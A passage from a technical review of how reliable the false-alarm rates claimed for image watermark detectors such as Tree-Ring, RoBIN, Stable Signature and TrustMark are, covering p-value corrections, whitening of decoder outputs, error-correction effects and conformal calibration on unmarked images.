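They also say that $|\mathcal M|$ is the wrong number of degrees of freedom, because half of the values in the disc are copies of the other half. Whether this is right depends on how one defines the variance. Suppose, as above, that $\sigma^2$ is the average of $|y_i|^2$. Then the real and imaginary parts of $y_i$ each have variance $\sigma^2/2$. If the key has the right symmetry, opposite frequencies contribute equally to the score, and together they contribute

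$$\frac{2|y_i-k_i|^2}{\sigma^2}=\frac{|y_i-k_i|^2}{\sigma^2/2},$$

which is a sum of two squared Gaussians with variance one. Each pair of frequencies therefore supplies two degrees of freedom. The value at the centre of the disc is its own opposite, so it is real and supplies one. The total is exactly $|\mathcal M|$. The objection does apply to software that treats all the real and imaginary parts as $2|\mathcal M|$ independent numbers, since only half of them are.

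With an asymmetric key, the part that breaks the symmetry adds a constant to the score of every unmarked image. The formula treats this constant as random, so the predicted scores are more spread out than the real ones and the p-values bunch in the middle.

Estimating the variance from the disc has a similar effect. Dividing by this estimate makes $\sum|y_i|^2/\sigma^2$ equal to $|\mathcal M|$ for every image, so only the angle between the recovered noise and the key can vary, as in a cosine detector. However, the formula still includes the variation in this sum that the division removed.

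The table shows how much these details matter on true Gaussian noise, for the 317-frequency disc and a key with the same power as the noise. It assumes that half of the asymmetric key's power is in the imaginary parts.

| Degrees of freedom | Key | Variance | Actual false alarm rate when the formula gives 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 317 | symmetric | known | 1% |
| 317 | asymmetric | known | 0.2% |
| 317 | symmetric | estimated from the disc | 0.3% |
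| 634 | symmetric | known | 5% |

Most of these errors would make the detector too conservative. Gesny and colleagues obtained uniform p-values, as one would expect if the variance was known or came from a much larger area than the disc. The larger problem appears when the noise comes from a real image.

### Noise recovered from photographs

Gesny and colleagues then inverted 1,300 photographs from MIRFlickR, a collection of Flickr images. With both versions of the detector, the p-values were abnormally low and not uniform. The repair had corrected the arithmetic, but the recovered noise didn't fit the assumption. The sample is large enough to show that the histogram has the wrong shape, but too small to measure very rare false alarms.

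There is little reason to expect that inverting a photograph will produce independent Gaussian noise. Researchers mix fresh random noise into each image when they train a diffusion model, but inversion adds no randomness. It computes every number in the recovered grid from the image, using the network's estimates of the noise in it. If the model generated the image, inversion approximately recovers the Gaussian noise it started from. A photograph did not start from such noise, and its clear skies and repeated textures can leave traces in the recovered grid. A test that uses only the model's own images as unmarked examples may therefore make the formula look more accurate than it is.

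Suppose that half of a photograph is sky, and that inversion returns zeros for the left half of the grid and independent Gaussian noise of variance two for the right half. The average variance is one, as it should be, but horizontally neighbouring values in the Fourier transform have a correlation of magnitude 0.64. A histogram of the Fourier values at any one frequency would still be Gaussian, because each value is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers. Real photographs are more complicated, but the example shows how the evidence could seem to support the formula even if it was wrong.

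Tree-Ring is especially sensitive to correlation because its key is constant on each ring, so the score depends on the sum of the recovered values around the ring. The outermost ring of the disc contains 64 frequencies, or 32 opposite pairs. A correlation of only 0.1 between the real parts of the values from different pairs doubles the standard deviation of their sum. If the same happened on every ring, a detector set with the formula for a false alarm rate of 1% would have an actual rate of about 8%, and one set for a rate of one in a million would have an actual rate of about 0.4%.

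Correlation of this kind would make very high p-values more common as well as very low ones. An excess of low ones alone must have another cause, such as recovered noise that is biased towards the key or a variance estimate that is too large for the disc. Gesny and colleagues don't separate these causes. *Detection Limits and Statistical Separability of Tree Ring Watermarks* compares Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the newer FLUX.1-dev and finds that the limits of inversion affect how well Tree-Ring separates marked from unmarked images, but it does not provide a corrected p-value.

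### Independent tests

Wen and colleagues do not appear to have replied to this criticism, and no independent group seems to have repeated the test on photographs. Other groups have run Tree-Ring many times, but they usually choose a distance threshold that produces 1% false alarms on their own unmarked images, so their results do not depend on the p-value formula.

*Invisible Watermarks* (2024) detected 99.6% of unedited marked images at that setting, close to the 100% in the original paper. Lee and Cho detected 95.7% with prompts from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned images, and 50.9% after cropping. *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) also fixed the false alarm rate at 1% when it ran Tree-Ring through StirMark, an older suite of image distortions. These experiments measure how robust the mark is, but they provide almost no evidence about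 whether a reported p-value of one in a million is correct.

The original results and a later test differ most on rotated images. Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUC, the probability that a random marked image gets a better score than a random unmarked one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For rotated images, the original AUC was 0.935, while *Invisible Watermarks* reported 0.463 with the same ring radius and guidance strength.

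In *RingID*, Ci, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that much of Tree-Ring's apparent robustness to rotation comes from the software discarding the imaginary part, rather than from the rings. This step halves the power of the marked disc, and moving its values closer to zero is enough to bring them closer to the key. In the supplementary material, Ci and colleagues calculate the effect for a simplified case. If unmarked noise and the key are independent and each have variance one, their difference has variance two. Halving the variance of the noise reduces this to 1.5, which multiplies the average distance by $\sqrt{1.5/2}=\sqrt3/2$, a drop of about 13%, even though the noise doesn't resemble the key.

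To see how much this helps real detection, they applied the same loss of power to the noise recovered from unmarked images. The AUC fell from 0.935 to 0.728 for rotated images and from 0.961 to 0.746 for cropped and rescaled images, but stayed at 1.000 for unedited images. They also tried a watermark with no fixed pattern, placing different random noise in the disc for each image and discarding the imaginary part. A detector that measured only the power in the disc had an AUC of 0.999 on unedited images.

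An unmarked image can also have unusually low power in the disc, which causes the same false alarm problem as the short feature vectors discussed earlier. The p-value formula avoids this problem by rescaling, but the results at a 1% false alarm rate generally use the raw distance.

In *A Crack in the Bark*, Lin and Juarez develop an attack that removes Tree-Ring watermarks. They also conclude that Tree-Ring's precision, the share of flagged images that actually carry the watermark, is too low for real-world use.

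### RoBIN

RoBIN is meant to change the image less than Tree-Ring does. Altering the starting noise can change the whole composition, so *ROBIN* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2024) inserts the rings later, once the content of the picture is set. This happens between steps 300 and 200, on a scale that runs from 1,000 for pure noise down to 0 for the finished image. An optimized signal, which acts like an extra prompt, then guides the model to hide the pattern during the remaining steps.

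RoBIN's detector inverts the image only as far as the step where the watermark was added. This takes about half a second, versus 2.6 seconds for Tree-Ring. The detector then computes the same average distance from the key and compares it with a threshold.

At an intermediate step, however, the grid is not supposed to be Gaussian noise. In a diffusion model, the grid at step $t$ is a mixture of the image $x_0$, in the model's compressed form, and noise $\epsilon$:

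$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as $t$ increases. With Stable Diffusion's usual settings, the weight on the image is about 0.07 at step 1,000. At step 250 it is about 0.82, and the weight on the noise is 0.57. Even perfect inversion to step 250 would therefore return a grid that contains most of the picture. Neighbouring parts of a picture tend to be similar, so the grid's values are strongly correlated, and they vary from one picture to another in ways that no single Gaussian distribution describes.

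Gesny and colleagues report that RoBIN's p-values are wrong for the same reason as Tree-Ring's, but by a larger amount. They tried to repair the detector without success and left it out of their comparison.

A guarantee based on a random key is not readily available either. Huang and colleagues optimize the key for strength, using 50 generated images and 1,000 rounds of adjustment, so its values no longer follow a simple known distribution. One could sample keys by running the optimization from many random starting points, but that would only estimate the random-key rate.

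Huang and colleagues evaluate detection by the AUC on 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images. RoBIN's average over six kinds of edit is 0.983, slightly better than Tree-Ring's 0.975. But the AUC is a poor guide to rare false alarms. If one unmarked image in a thousand scored better than every marked image, and the rest scored worse than every marked image, the AUC would be 0.999. The false alarm rate would still be at least one in a thousand at any threshold that detected a marked image.

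### Redrawing the rings

For Tree-Ring, Gesny and colleagues avoid modelling the recovered noise by using a random-key p-value, the probability that a newly drawn key would be as close to the image as the actual key.

The key now has the proper symmetry, so only half of the disc matters. Let ring $j$ have $D_j$ frequencies in that half, with recovered values $\hat z_{i,j}$. Let $\lambda_j$ be the average of these values and $U_j$ the key's random value for the ring. The squared distance splits into two parts:

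$$\sum_j\sum_{i=1}^{D_j}|\hat z_{i,j}-U_j|^2=\sum_j D_j|U_j-\lambda_j|^2+\sum_j\sum_{i=1}^{D_j}|\hat z_{i,j}-\lambda_j|^2 .$$

The last part measures how much the recovered values vary within each ring. It doesn't involve the key, so it is constant for a given image. All the randomness is in the first part, and the designer knows its distribution because they chose how to draw $U_j$.

Gesny and colleagues draw $U_j$ from a complex Gaussian distribution with average squared size one. Its real and imaginary parts each have variance one half, so $2|U_j-\lambda_j|^2$ has a noncentral chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and noncentrality $2|\lambda_j|^2$. If $u_j$ are the values of the actual key, the p-value is

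$$p=\Pr\Big(\sum_j\frac{D_j}{2}\,\chi^2_2\big(2|\lambda_j|^2\big)\le\sum_j D_j|u_j-\lambda_j|^2\Big),$$

where the chi-squared variables for different rings are independent. The published formula for the constant part contains $|\lambda_j|^2/D_j$ where it should have $D_j|\lambda_j|^2$. The printed version would be right if $\lambda_j$ were the sum of the values on the ring, but the paper defines it as their average.

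Suppose there is a single ring, the recovered values average 0.9, and the key's value is 1. A new key would match at least as closely if it fell within 0.1 of 0.9 in the complex plane. The probability of this is about $0.1^2\times e^{-0.81}$, or 0.4%.

With several rings of different sizes, there is no such simple expression, because the larger rings have more weight. Ruben's method, published in 1962, rewrites the distribution of the weighted sum $Q$ as a mixture of ordinary chi-squared distributions:

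$$\Pr(Q\le q)=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}a_n\Pr\big(\chi^2_{2J+2n}\le q/\beta\big),$$

where $J$ is the number of rings. A recursion gives the coefficients $a_n$ from the weights and noncentralities. If $\beta$ is no larger than the smallest weight, the coefficients are nonnegative and add up to one. The software can therefore stop after a finite number of terms and know that the error is at most the sum of the coefficients it left out. This makes it possible to calculate very small p-values without simulating billions of keys.

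Correlations in the recovered noise no longer affect the validity of the p-value. An operator who keeps one key can still draw a bad one, and Tree-Ring is especially vulnerable because its distance depends on the size of the key's values as well as their pattern. On noise that fits the original assumption, the values around a ring mostly cancel, so the averages $\lambda_j$ are small. A key with unusually small values is then close to nearly every unmarked image.

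With ten rings in the 317-frequency disc, one key in a thousand is so weak that a typical unmarked image would get a p-value of about 0.5%. With that key, a detector set for a false alarm rate of 1% would flag most unmarked images. An operator can avoid this by rejecting weak keys before use. Discarding the weakest 1% raises the false alarm rate over random keys by a factor of at most 1/0.99 for any image, so the guarantee barely changes.

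### What the corrected detector can still find

After the correction, Tree-Ring still works very well on unedited images. Gesny and colleagues measured the lowest false alarm rate at which the detector still found 90% of marked images made with Stable Diffusion 2. They report the results as powers of ten, which the table converts into rates.

| Edit | Power of ten | False alarm rate at 90% detection |
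|---|---|---|
| None | −11.7 | 2 in a trillion |
| Gaussian blur | −9.1 | 0.8 in a billion |
| Contrast doubled | −6.5 | 0.3 in a million |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | −4.3 | 50 in a million |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | −0.8 | 16% |
| 50% crop | −0.4 | 40% |

Only the first three rows therefore allow 90% detection at one false alarm in a million. After the crop, finding 90% of the marked images would mean flagging about 40% of the unmarked ones. If the detector were still set for one false alarm in a million, it would miss far more than 10% of the marked images that had been cropped.

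The result for rotation is surprising, since Gesny and colleagues describe Tree-Ring as robust to rotation by design. Their measurement doesn't support that for a quarter turn. Ci and colleagues attribute the weakness to the loss of part of the pattern, the asymmetry of the disc, and the cropping of corners during rotation. A quarter turn of a square image need not crop any corners, so the first two explanations are more relevant here.

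Lee and Cho recovered some of the lost robustness by giving the rings the proper symmetry and applying the Fourier transform only to the central 44×44 part of the grid, which is less exposed to cropping. At a measured false alarm rate of 1%, their version detected all of the cropped images made with MS-COCO prompts, compared with about half for the original. Because both features changed in this comparison, it doesn't show how much the symmetry contributed. They also did not test the detector at false alarm rates anywhere near one in a million.

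## Experiments on trained watermark decoders, which threshold a correlation or a bit count

Trained decoders are easier to test than Tree-Ring because the detector passes each image through a neural network once, without inversion. Researchers can therefore run a million unmarked images through it and check the outputs against the assumptions behind the false alarm formulas. The cosine formula requires isotropic outputs, and the bit-count formula requires fair, independent bits. Training does not guarantee either property. Stable Signature's extractor, for example, is trained to recover messages from marked images, and its training loss does not depend on its output for unmarked images.

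### Three decoders on a million unmarked images

Gesny and colleagues examined Stable Signature's extractor, TrustMark and VideoSeal. They left out the correction that Stable Signature normally applies, so that they could see the raw behaviour of all three networks. They took a million images from ELSA-D3, a dataset for research on detecting AI-generated images, and resized them to the size each network expects. For each image $x^{(i)}$ they recorded the outputs $\phi(x^{(i)})$, which are 48 numbers for Stable Signature, 100 for TrustMark and 256 for VideoSeal. From the $n$ images they estimated the mean and the covariance matrix:

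$$b=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(x^{(i)}),\qquad \Sigma=\frac1{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\phi(x^{(i)})-b\big)\big(\phi(x^{(i)})-b\big)^{\top}.$$

If the outputs were isotropic, $b$ would be close to zero, and $\Sigma$ would have equal variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All three decoders failed this test, with outputs that were strongly biased, strongly correlated or both.

Gesny and colleagues then measured how this affects false alarms. They drew ten random keys and computed the cosine between each key and each of the million outputs. For every threshold between $-1$ and $1$, they compared the share of cosines above it with the share the formula predicts. The two shares matched closely.

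Averaging over random keys hides bias, as the theory predicts, so this agreement doesn't show that the decoders are unbiased. But false alarm rates can't be negative, so if ten keys average one in a million, none of them can exceed ten in a million.

The measured false alarm rate was, however, about one in 100 at a threshold with a theoretical rate of one in a million when the key was chosen to match the bias. Each entry of this key, $\operatorname{sign}(b)/\sqrt M$, has the same sign as the corresponding average output. Gesny and colleagues chose it as a worst case and call the choice dishonest, so the figure does not describe a typical key. In the Gaussian model discussed earlier, with 256 independent outputs, a bias of only about 0.16 standard deviations per output would be enough to produce this rate.

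Such a key would also make the watermark look more robust. Unmarked images already score fairly high with it, so a cropped or compressed image can pass the threshold with less of its mark left. A designer could report excellent detection at a nominal false alarm rate of one in a million, and readers would notice the problem only if somebody tested the key on unmarked images. A designer could also choose such a key by accident, by trying many and keeping the one with the best detection results.

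### Whitening the outputs

To repair the detectors, Gesny and colleagues add a whitening step between the network and the cosine:

1. Run the decoder on a large set of unmarked images and estimate $b$ and $\Sigma$.
2. Find the Cholesky factor of $\Sigma$, which is the lower triangular matrix $L$ with a positive diagonal that satisfies $\Sigma=LL^{\top}$.
3. For each new image, subtract the mean and multiply by the inverse of $L$:

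$$\phi_w(x)=L^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-b\big).$$

Because of the triangular shape, the last step handles the outputs in order. The software divides the first centred output by its standard deviation. It then subtracts from the second the part predictable from the first, and rescales the remainder to variance one. It does the same for each later output, subtracting whatever is predictable from the earlier ones.

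Suppose a decoder has two outputs with mean $(1,0)$ and

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An image with outputs $(5,3)$ becomes $(4,3)$ after subtracting the mean. The first whitened value is $4/2=2$, and the second is $3-2=1$. Over all unmarked images, the two whitened values have mean zero, variance one and no correlation.

Whitening changes the coordinates in which the detector compares the outputs with the key, which matters if the embedder is already trained. If marking an image pushes the raw outputs in the direction $u$, it pushes the whitened outputs in the direction $L^{-1}u$. A detector that still compares the whitened outputs with $u$ could miss marks it would otherwise find. The designer should therefore transform the key as well or train the embedder against the whitened decoder.

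Gesny and colleagues tested the corrected detectors on two sets of a million images each, one from ELSA-D3 and one from MIRFLICKR. The measured false alarm rates now followed the formula, both for random keys and for the key based on the original bias. The MIRFLICKR result is more convincing because the mean and covariance came from ELSA-D3, and the correction still worked on photographs from a different source.

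They state that they could verify the agreement only down to a rate of about one in a million, and even there the evidence is thin, with about one expected false alarm per key. They also say that the agreement is much closer than the estimation uncertainty, which they give as

$$\gamma=\sqrt{-\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{\alpha}{2}}$$

at confidence level $1-\alpha$. For a million images and 95% confidence, $\gamma$ is 0.0014, or 1,400 in a million. A margin of that size is useful for checking a rate of 10%, but not for checking one in a million.

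They conclude that the rates match for any key, but the experiment doesn't support such a broad claim. A key aligned with the original bias is no longer a demanding test once whitening has removed that bias. A harmful key would now have to point towards a cluster of unusual images that remains after whitening, and finding one would require searching the whitened outputs.

Sampling error in the correction is a minor concern. In whitened coordinates, the error in the estimated mean has a typical length of $\sqrt{M/n}$, which is 0.016 standard deviations for $M = 256$ outputs and $n = 10^6$ images. A larger error could arise if the detector were used on images unlike those used to estimate $b$ and $\Sigma$.

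Gesny and Giboulot whitened VideoSeal and TrustMark in the same way before comparing them with Broken Arrows, and they warn that designers need to check isotropy carefully when converting a message decoder into a zero-bit detector. Their experiments tested watermark-removal attacks on 200 photographs, each with a new key, so the results add little evidence about the false alarm rate of a fixed key.

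### Stable Signature's earlier correction

Fernandez and colleagues had already noticed the problem in 2023. The bits that their extractor returned for unmarked images were correlated and highly biased, and adding penalties to the training loss did not solve this. They therefore whitened the outputs after training, using principal component analysis instead of a Cholesky factor. This method writes the covariance as $\Sigma=U\Lambda U^{\top}$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions and $\Lambda$ contains the variance along each. The corrected output is

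$$\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}\big(\phi(x)-b\big).$$

The two corrections differ only by a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so both give uncorrelated outputs with variance one. If the whitened outputs are isotropic, the choice between them does not affect the false alarm rate. Otherwise it can affect the rate, especially for a detector that counts bits, because rotating the outputs changes which of them are positive.

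Stable Signature adds the whitening to the extractor as a final layer. Fernandez and colleagues do this before they retrain the image generator's decoder, so the generator learns to produce images that give the right bits after whitening, and the key needs no separate adjustment.

To check the result, they generated 5,000 unmarked images and measured how often each bit was 1. Before whitening, one bit was 1 in 95% of the images. After whitening, the most biased bit was 1 in 68% of them. In a simulation with 5,000 strings of fair coin flips, the highest figure was 52%, so whitening greatly reduced the bias but did not remove it.

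Fernandez and colleagues suggest that generated images differ from the photographs used for whitening. This is plausible, but image size could also have contributed, because they computed the correction on photographs of 256×256 pixels and tested it on generated images of 512×512. They also describe the whitening set inconsistently, as 10,000 images in one appendix and 1,000 in another.

Whitening can leave bits unfair even when the images come from the same population. It sets the mean of each output to zero, but a bit is fair only if its output is positive half the time. For example, an output that equals 0.5 for two thirds of images and $-1$ for the rest has a mean of zero but produces a 1 two thirds of the time.

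The effect of the remaining bias depends on the other bits and the key. If 47 bits were fair and one had a 68% chance of matching, the false alarm rate at a threshold of 41 matches would rise only from 0.31 to 0.39 in a million. If all 48 bits were independent and equally biased, and the key matched the more likely value of each, the rate would be about 0.5%. Fernandez and colleagues give the average for only the most biased bit, so their figures don't show where the rate for the worst key falls between these extremes.

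They also measured false alarms directly, on 1.4 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They compared the extracted bits with ten random keys and averaged the false alarm rates. The average matched the binomial formula almost exactly at higher rates but was slightly below it for rates under one in a million. At 41 matches, the formula predicts only about four false alarms among the 14 million comparisons, so chance could easily explain the shortfall there.

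This test could not show whether whitening had worked, because it averaged over random keys. The raw decoders that Gesny and colleagues examined passed the same kind of test despite their bias. The per-bit averages are more informative, though they come from far fewer images.

### Accepting any valid codeword

TrustMark's embedder adds check bits to the message to form a codeword, and its blind detector reports a mark whenever it can correct the decoded bits to a valid codeword. According to Docs.rs' *trustmark 0.2.2*, the documentation for a Rust version of the software, a failed correction returns the same error whether the image had no valid watermark or its watermark is too damaged to recover.

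Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this detector in their October 2026 benchmark of watermarks and fingerprints for tracing the origin of media files. They work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops content-provenance software. They state that the company developed none of the methods in the benchmark and has no commercial relationship with the people who did.

Their test set was small, with 85 unmarked images. It consisted of 77 images from three standard photographic collections and eight panoramas with high dynamic range. They ran each decoder on four versions of every image: the original, a JPEG copy at quality 75, a copy at half size, and a crop that kept 70% of each side. This gave 340 decodes for each of TrustMark's four variants:

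| TrustMark variant | Decodes with a false detection | Images with at least one | 95% upper limit for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 of 340 (2.1%) | 5 of 85 (5.9%) | 13% |
| Q | 9 of 340 (2.6%) | 8 of 85 (9.4%) | 18% |
| B | 13 of 340 (3.8%) | 10 of 85 (11.8%) | 21% |
| C | 15 of 340 (4.4%) | 13 of 85 (15.3%) | 25% |

The headline range of 5.9% to 15.3% counts an image as a false alarm if the detector fired on any of its four versions. For a platform that checks each upload once, the relevant rates are those in the first column of percentages, which are between 2.1% and 4.4%.

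Kazempourradi and colleagues explain the false detections by the error correction. In the mode they used, the 100 transmitted bits consist of a 61-bit payload, 35 check bits and four version bits, and the software corrects up to five errors. A random string has almost no chance of falling within five errors of any particular codeword. But there are $2^{61}$ codewords, one for every possible payload, and the detector accepts all of them. The share of random strings that it accepts is

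$$\frac{2^{61}}{2^{96}}\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{96}{i}\approx 0.19\%.$$

This is well below the measured rates. A likely reason is that TrustMark has four such modes, or schemas. According to a copy of its documentation hosted by Socket, two of the version bits specify which schema applies. On an unmarked image those two bits are as arbitrary as the rest, so a detector that follows them will often use a schema with weaker protection:

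| Payload bits | Check bits | Errors corrected | Share of random strings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 56 | 8 | 2 in a million |
| 61 | 35 | 5 | 0.19% |
| 68 | 28 | 4 | 1.3% |
| 75 | 21 | 3 | 7.0% |

If all four schemas are equally likely, the average false detection rate is 2.1%, close to the rates measured for variants P and Q. With four independent attempts per image, about 8% of images would have at least one false detection. Most of the false detections could therefore occur even if the decoder returned fair, independent bits, and whitening would not remove them.

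An expected-payload test accepts only one message, but its threshold of 74 matches allows 26 bit errors, while the blind detector corrects only five. Its false alarm rate is still thousands of times lower, because it compares the image with one string instead of $2^{61}$. Accepting any codeword amounts to testing the image against that many keys without raising the threshold.

The benchmark also shows that an expected-payload test can detect a watermark despite some bit errors. For PixelSeal, a recent 256-bit watermark from Meta, at one of its weaker settings, 98.8% of bits were decoded correctly after JPEG compression at quality 75. Only 32% of the compressed images had all 256 bits correct, but all of the compressed images passed the expected-payload test.

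The verifier must know which payload to expect. Kazempourradi and colleagues have in mind a provenance service that records which payload each file should carry. A platform that receives an image without such a record can instead check whether the decoded payload is in a registry of payloads in use. If a million of the $2^{61}$ possible payloads are registered, a payload decoded by mistake is very unlikely to be one of them, provided that such mistakes aren't biased towards registered payloads.

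Another solution is to reserve part of the payload. Suppose an operator accepts only the 61-bit schema and fixes nine payload bits in advance. With fair bits, the schema matches one time in four, the error correction succeeds 0.19% of the time, and the nine fixed bits match one time in 512. The combined false alarm rate is about 0.9 in a million, and 52 bits remain for the message.

### Counting matches in the same decodes

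Kazempourradi and colleagues also applied the expected-payload test to the outputs from their 85 unmarked images. They compared each decode with the payload assigned to that image and with a list of 50 unrelated payloads, for a total of 17,340 comparisons for each TrustMark variant. None reached the threshold of 74 matches. The highest count was 71 for variant B and 69 for the other three. The highest counts for VideoSeal and PixelSeal were 161 and 158 of 256, both below the required 167.

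These maxima are close to what chance would produce. In the same number of comparisons between fair random strings, the highest count would typically be around 70 of 100 or 160 of 256. The full distribution of match counts for PixelSeal also follows the binomial curve closely.

This result and the strong bias or correlation that Gesny and colleagues found in TrustMark and VideoSeal can both be correct, because the benchmark gives each image its own pseudorandom payload. Comparing biased outputs with many random payloads gives a distribution close to the binomial one, for the same reason that the ten random keys did. Kazempourradi and colleagues could have revealed the bias by reporting the average of each decoded bit, or separate match distributions for individual payloads, although 85 images would give only rough estimates.

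They treat the 17,000 comparisons with unrelated payloads as a consistency check because these reuse the same 340 decodes. When each image is counted once, zero false matches among 85 images gives a 95% upper limit of 4.2% on the false match rate.

### Flat graphics, screenshots and processed photographs

The largest tests of trained decoders used MIRFLICKR, ImageNet and MS-COCO, which all contain mostly photographs. *WARP* used MS-COCO to test TrustMark's bits. It also repeated its robustness tests, which measure how well watermarks survive editing, on five datasets with images from 299×299 to 2040×1300 pixels. It computed the thresholds from the formula each time, so these results do not show how often the detector flags unmarked images.

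A low overall false alarm rate can hide a high rate for one kind of image. Suppose that screenshots make up one in 1,000 images in a test set, and that the detector flags one screenshot in 1,000 and nothing else. The overall rate is then one in a million, as the formula might predict. On a service where half of the uploads are screenshots, the same detector would flag 500 in every million uploads.

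The few measurements of false alarms by image content mostly concern TrustMark's blind detector. Kazempourradi and colleagues found false detections in up to three of the eight high-dynamic-range panoramas. With so few images, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 9% to 76%. If the decoded bits were coin flips, three or more of the eight panoramas would give false detections about 2% of the time, which isn't very surprising across four variants and four groups of images. The result is a reason to test more panoramas, but it is weak evidence that they are especially prone to false alarms.

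The same benchmark includes a larger test on product photographs from Amazon listings, many with white backgrounds. The blind detector for variant Q fired on 2.71% of 18,000 edited versions of unmarked photographs. The edits included screenshots, meme captions, text overlays, pixelation and strong colour changes. This rate is close to the 2.6% per decode on the smaller set, as expected if the error correction is the main cause.

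That figure is an average over about 35 kinds of edit. If one kind had a rate of 20% and the others 2.2%, the average would still be about 2.7%. Kazempourradi and colleagues did not compare these decodes with the registered payloads, so the experiment doesn't show whether screenshots or captioned images tend to match a particular key.

A correction fitted to one set of images may not fully carry over to another. The clearest sign of this is Stable Signature's remaining bias, since whitening on small photographs left one bit at 68% on larger generated images. The successful transfer from ELSA-D3 to MIRFLICKR is encouraging, but it does not show how a correction would perform on a collection made up entirely of logos or screenshots.

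Fernandez and colleagues could not recover Stable Signature's mark from crops of blue sky, and Gesny and colleagues found that images with flat skies and little texture were the hardest to watermark. These findings concern missed marks, but they suggest that flat images, including flat graphics, give a decoder little information. Its outputs may then depend mostly on constants the network learned in training, and many different flat images could form a cluster of the kind described earlier, which a single key can flag all at once.

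Solid-colour images are the simplest case, because three numbers describe each one completely. The decoder's outputs for all of them therefore lie on a surface with at most three dimensions, even if the decoder produces 256 numbers per image. The cosine formula assumes that outputs spread evenly over all directions, which these cannot do. Ordinary 8-bit images allow only 16.8 million colours, so an operator could run the detector on every solid colour and find exactly which ones its key would flag.

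## Calibration: setting the threshold from a sample of unmarked images

An operator can test every solid colour but not every photograph or screenshot, so for most images they have to estimate the false alarm rate from a sample. To calibrate the detector, they run it on a collection of unmarked images and choose the threshold from the scores. This method needs no formula for the decoder's outputs, and it controls the fixed-key rate for the key in use. However, it needs a very large sample when false alarms are rare.

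### Quantiles and conformal p-values

The simplest rule is to set the threshold so that the desired share of unmarked images scores above it. With 1,000 images and a target of 1%, this is the 11th-highest score, because ten scores lie above it. Luo and Ding (2026), in *ADD for Multi-Bit Image Watermarking*, suggest this rule for their post-hoc watermark, which adds one learned pattern to the image for each bit of the message. Their detector takes the dot product of the image with each pattern and adds up the absolute values. They model these dot products as independent Gaussians on unmarked images, but the quantiles of the sum still have no simple formula.

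If the verifier has a list of the messages in use, ADD's score is the best match over the list. Calibrating the threshold on this maximum accounts for every message, so the operator doesn't have to divide the allowed false alarm rate among them. The operator must recalibrate whenever the list grows.

With 1,000 unmarked images and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the 11th-highest score is slightly too low a threshold. A new unmarked image is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, and 11 of those places are above the threshold. The expected false alarm rate is therefore 11/1,001, or about 1.1%. With 100 images, the same rule sets the threshold at the second-highest score, and the expected rate is 2/101, nearly twice the target.

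The conformal p-value avoids this error by counting the new image as part of the sample. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, use it for text watermarks, and the mathematics is the same for images. If the calibration images have scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and the new image $x$ has score $s(x)$, then

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

For example, if 4 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 5/1,000.

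This p-value is valid if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The proof takes only a few lines. Let $k$ be a whole number. The p-value is at most $k/(n+1)$ exactly when at most $k$ of the $n+1$ scores, including the new image's own, are as high as the new image's score. In any list of $n+1$ scores, at most $k$ images can have this property, since only the top $k$ places qualify and ties can only disqualify some of them. Exchangeability makes the new image equally likely to occupy any place in the list, so

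$$\Pr\Big(p(X)\le\frac{k}{n+1}\Big)\le\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

The proof does not depend on the decoder or on the shape of the null distribution, so the outputs can be biased, correlated or heavy-tailed. The key can also be a fixed string chosen for convenience, provided that nobody used the calibration images to choose it.

The smallest p-value the formula can produce is $1/(n+1)$, for an image that scores higher than the whole calibration set. A detector with a target false alarm rate of 1% therefore needs at least 99 calibration images before it can flag anything, and a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

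Rounding also matters in small samples. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025), which applies conformal tests to watermarked student essays, reports that the false positive rate approached the nominal 5% as the calibration set grew. The formula predicts such a trend. With 30 essays, the highest attainable rate that does not exceed 5% is 1/31, or 3.2%, and with 200 it is 10/201, or just under 5%.

### The rate for one calibration set

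The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. Suppose the images are independent, the scores have no ties, and the detector flags any image that scores above the $k$-th highest calibration score. The false alarm rate of that threshold then follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. Its mean is $k/(n+1)$, in agreement with the proof, but the spread can be large.

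Delbianco and colleagues estimate that, with a target false alarm rate of $\alpha$ and $n$ calibration samples, the actual rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$. In their simulations with 500 calibration texts and a target of 1%, the average rate was between 0.86% and 1.05%, and the standard deviation was 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points.

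The false alarm rate varies most between calibration sets when the threshold is the highest score in the set. With 999,999 images, the average rate is one in a million, but 37% of calibration sets give a higher rate and 5% give a rate above three in a million. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million needs about three million images.

### What breaks exchangeability

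Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Images drawn at random without replacement from a fixed archive are exchangeable, even though each draw affects the next. In practice, the assumption usually fails because the calibration images differ from those the detector is used on.

A detector calibrated on photographs may not keep its guaranteed false alarm rate on screenshots, and one calibrated on original files may not keep it on compressed or cropped copies. Delbianco and colleagues simulated such a mismatch with marked texts. They calibrated on unedited texts so that the detector would wrongly rule out the watermark in 10% of marked texts, then replaced 15% of the words or word fragments in the test texts. The error rate rose to between 80% and 99.8%. Their example concerns missed marks, but the false alarm rate can also rise if editing raises the scores of unmarked images.

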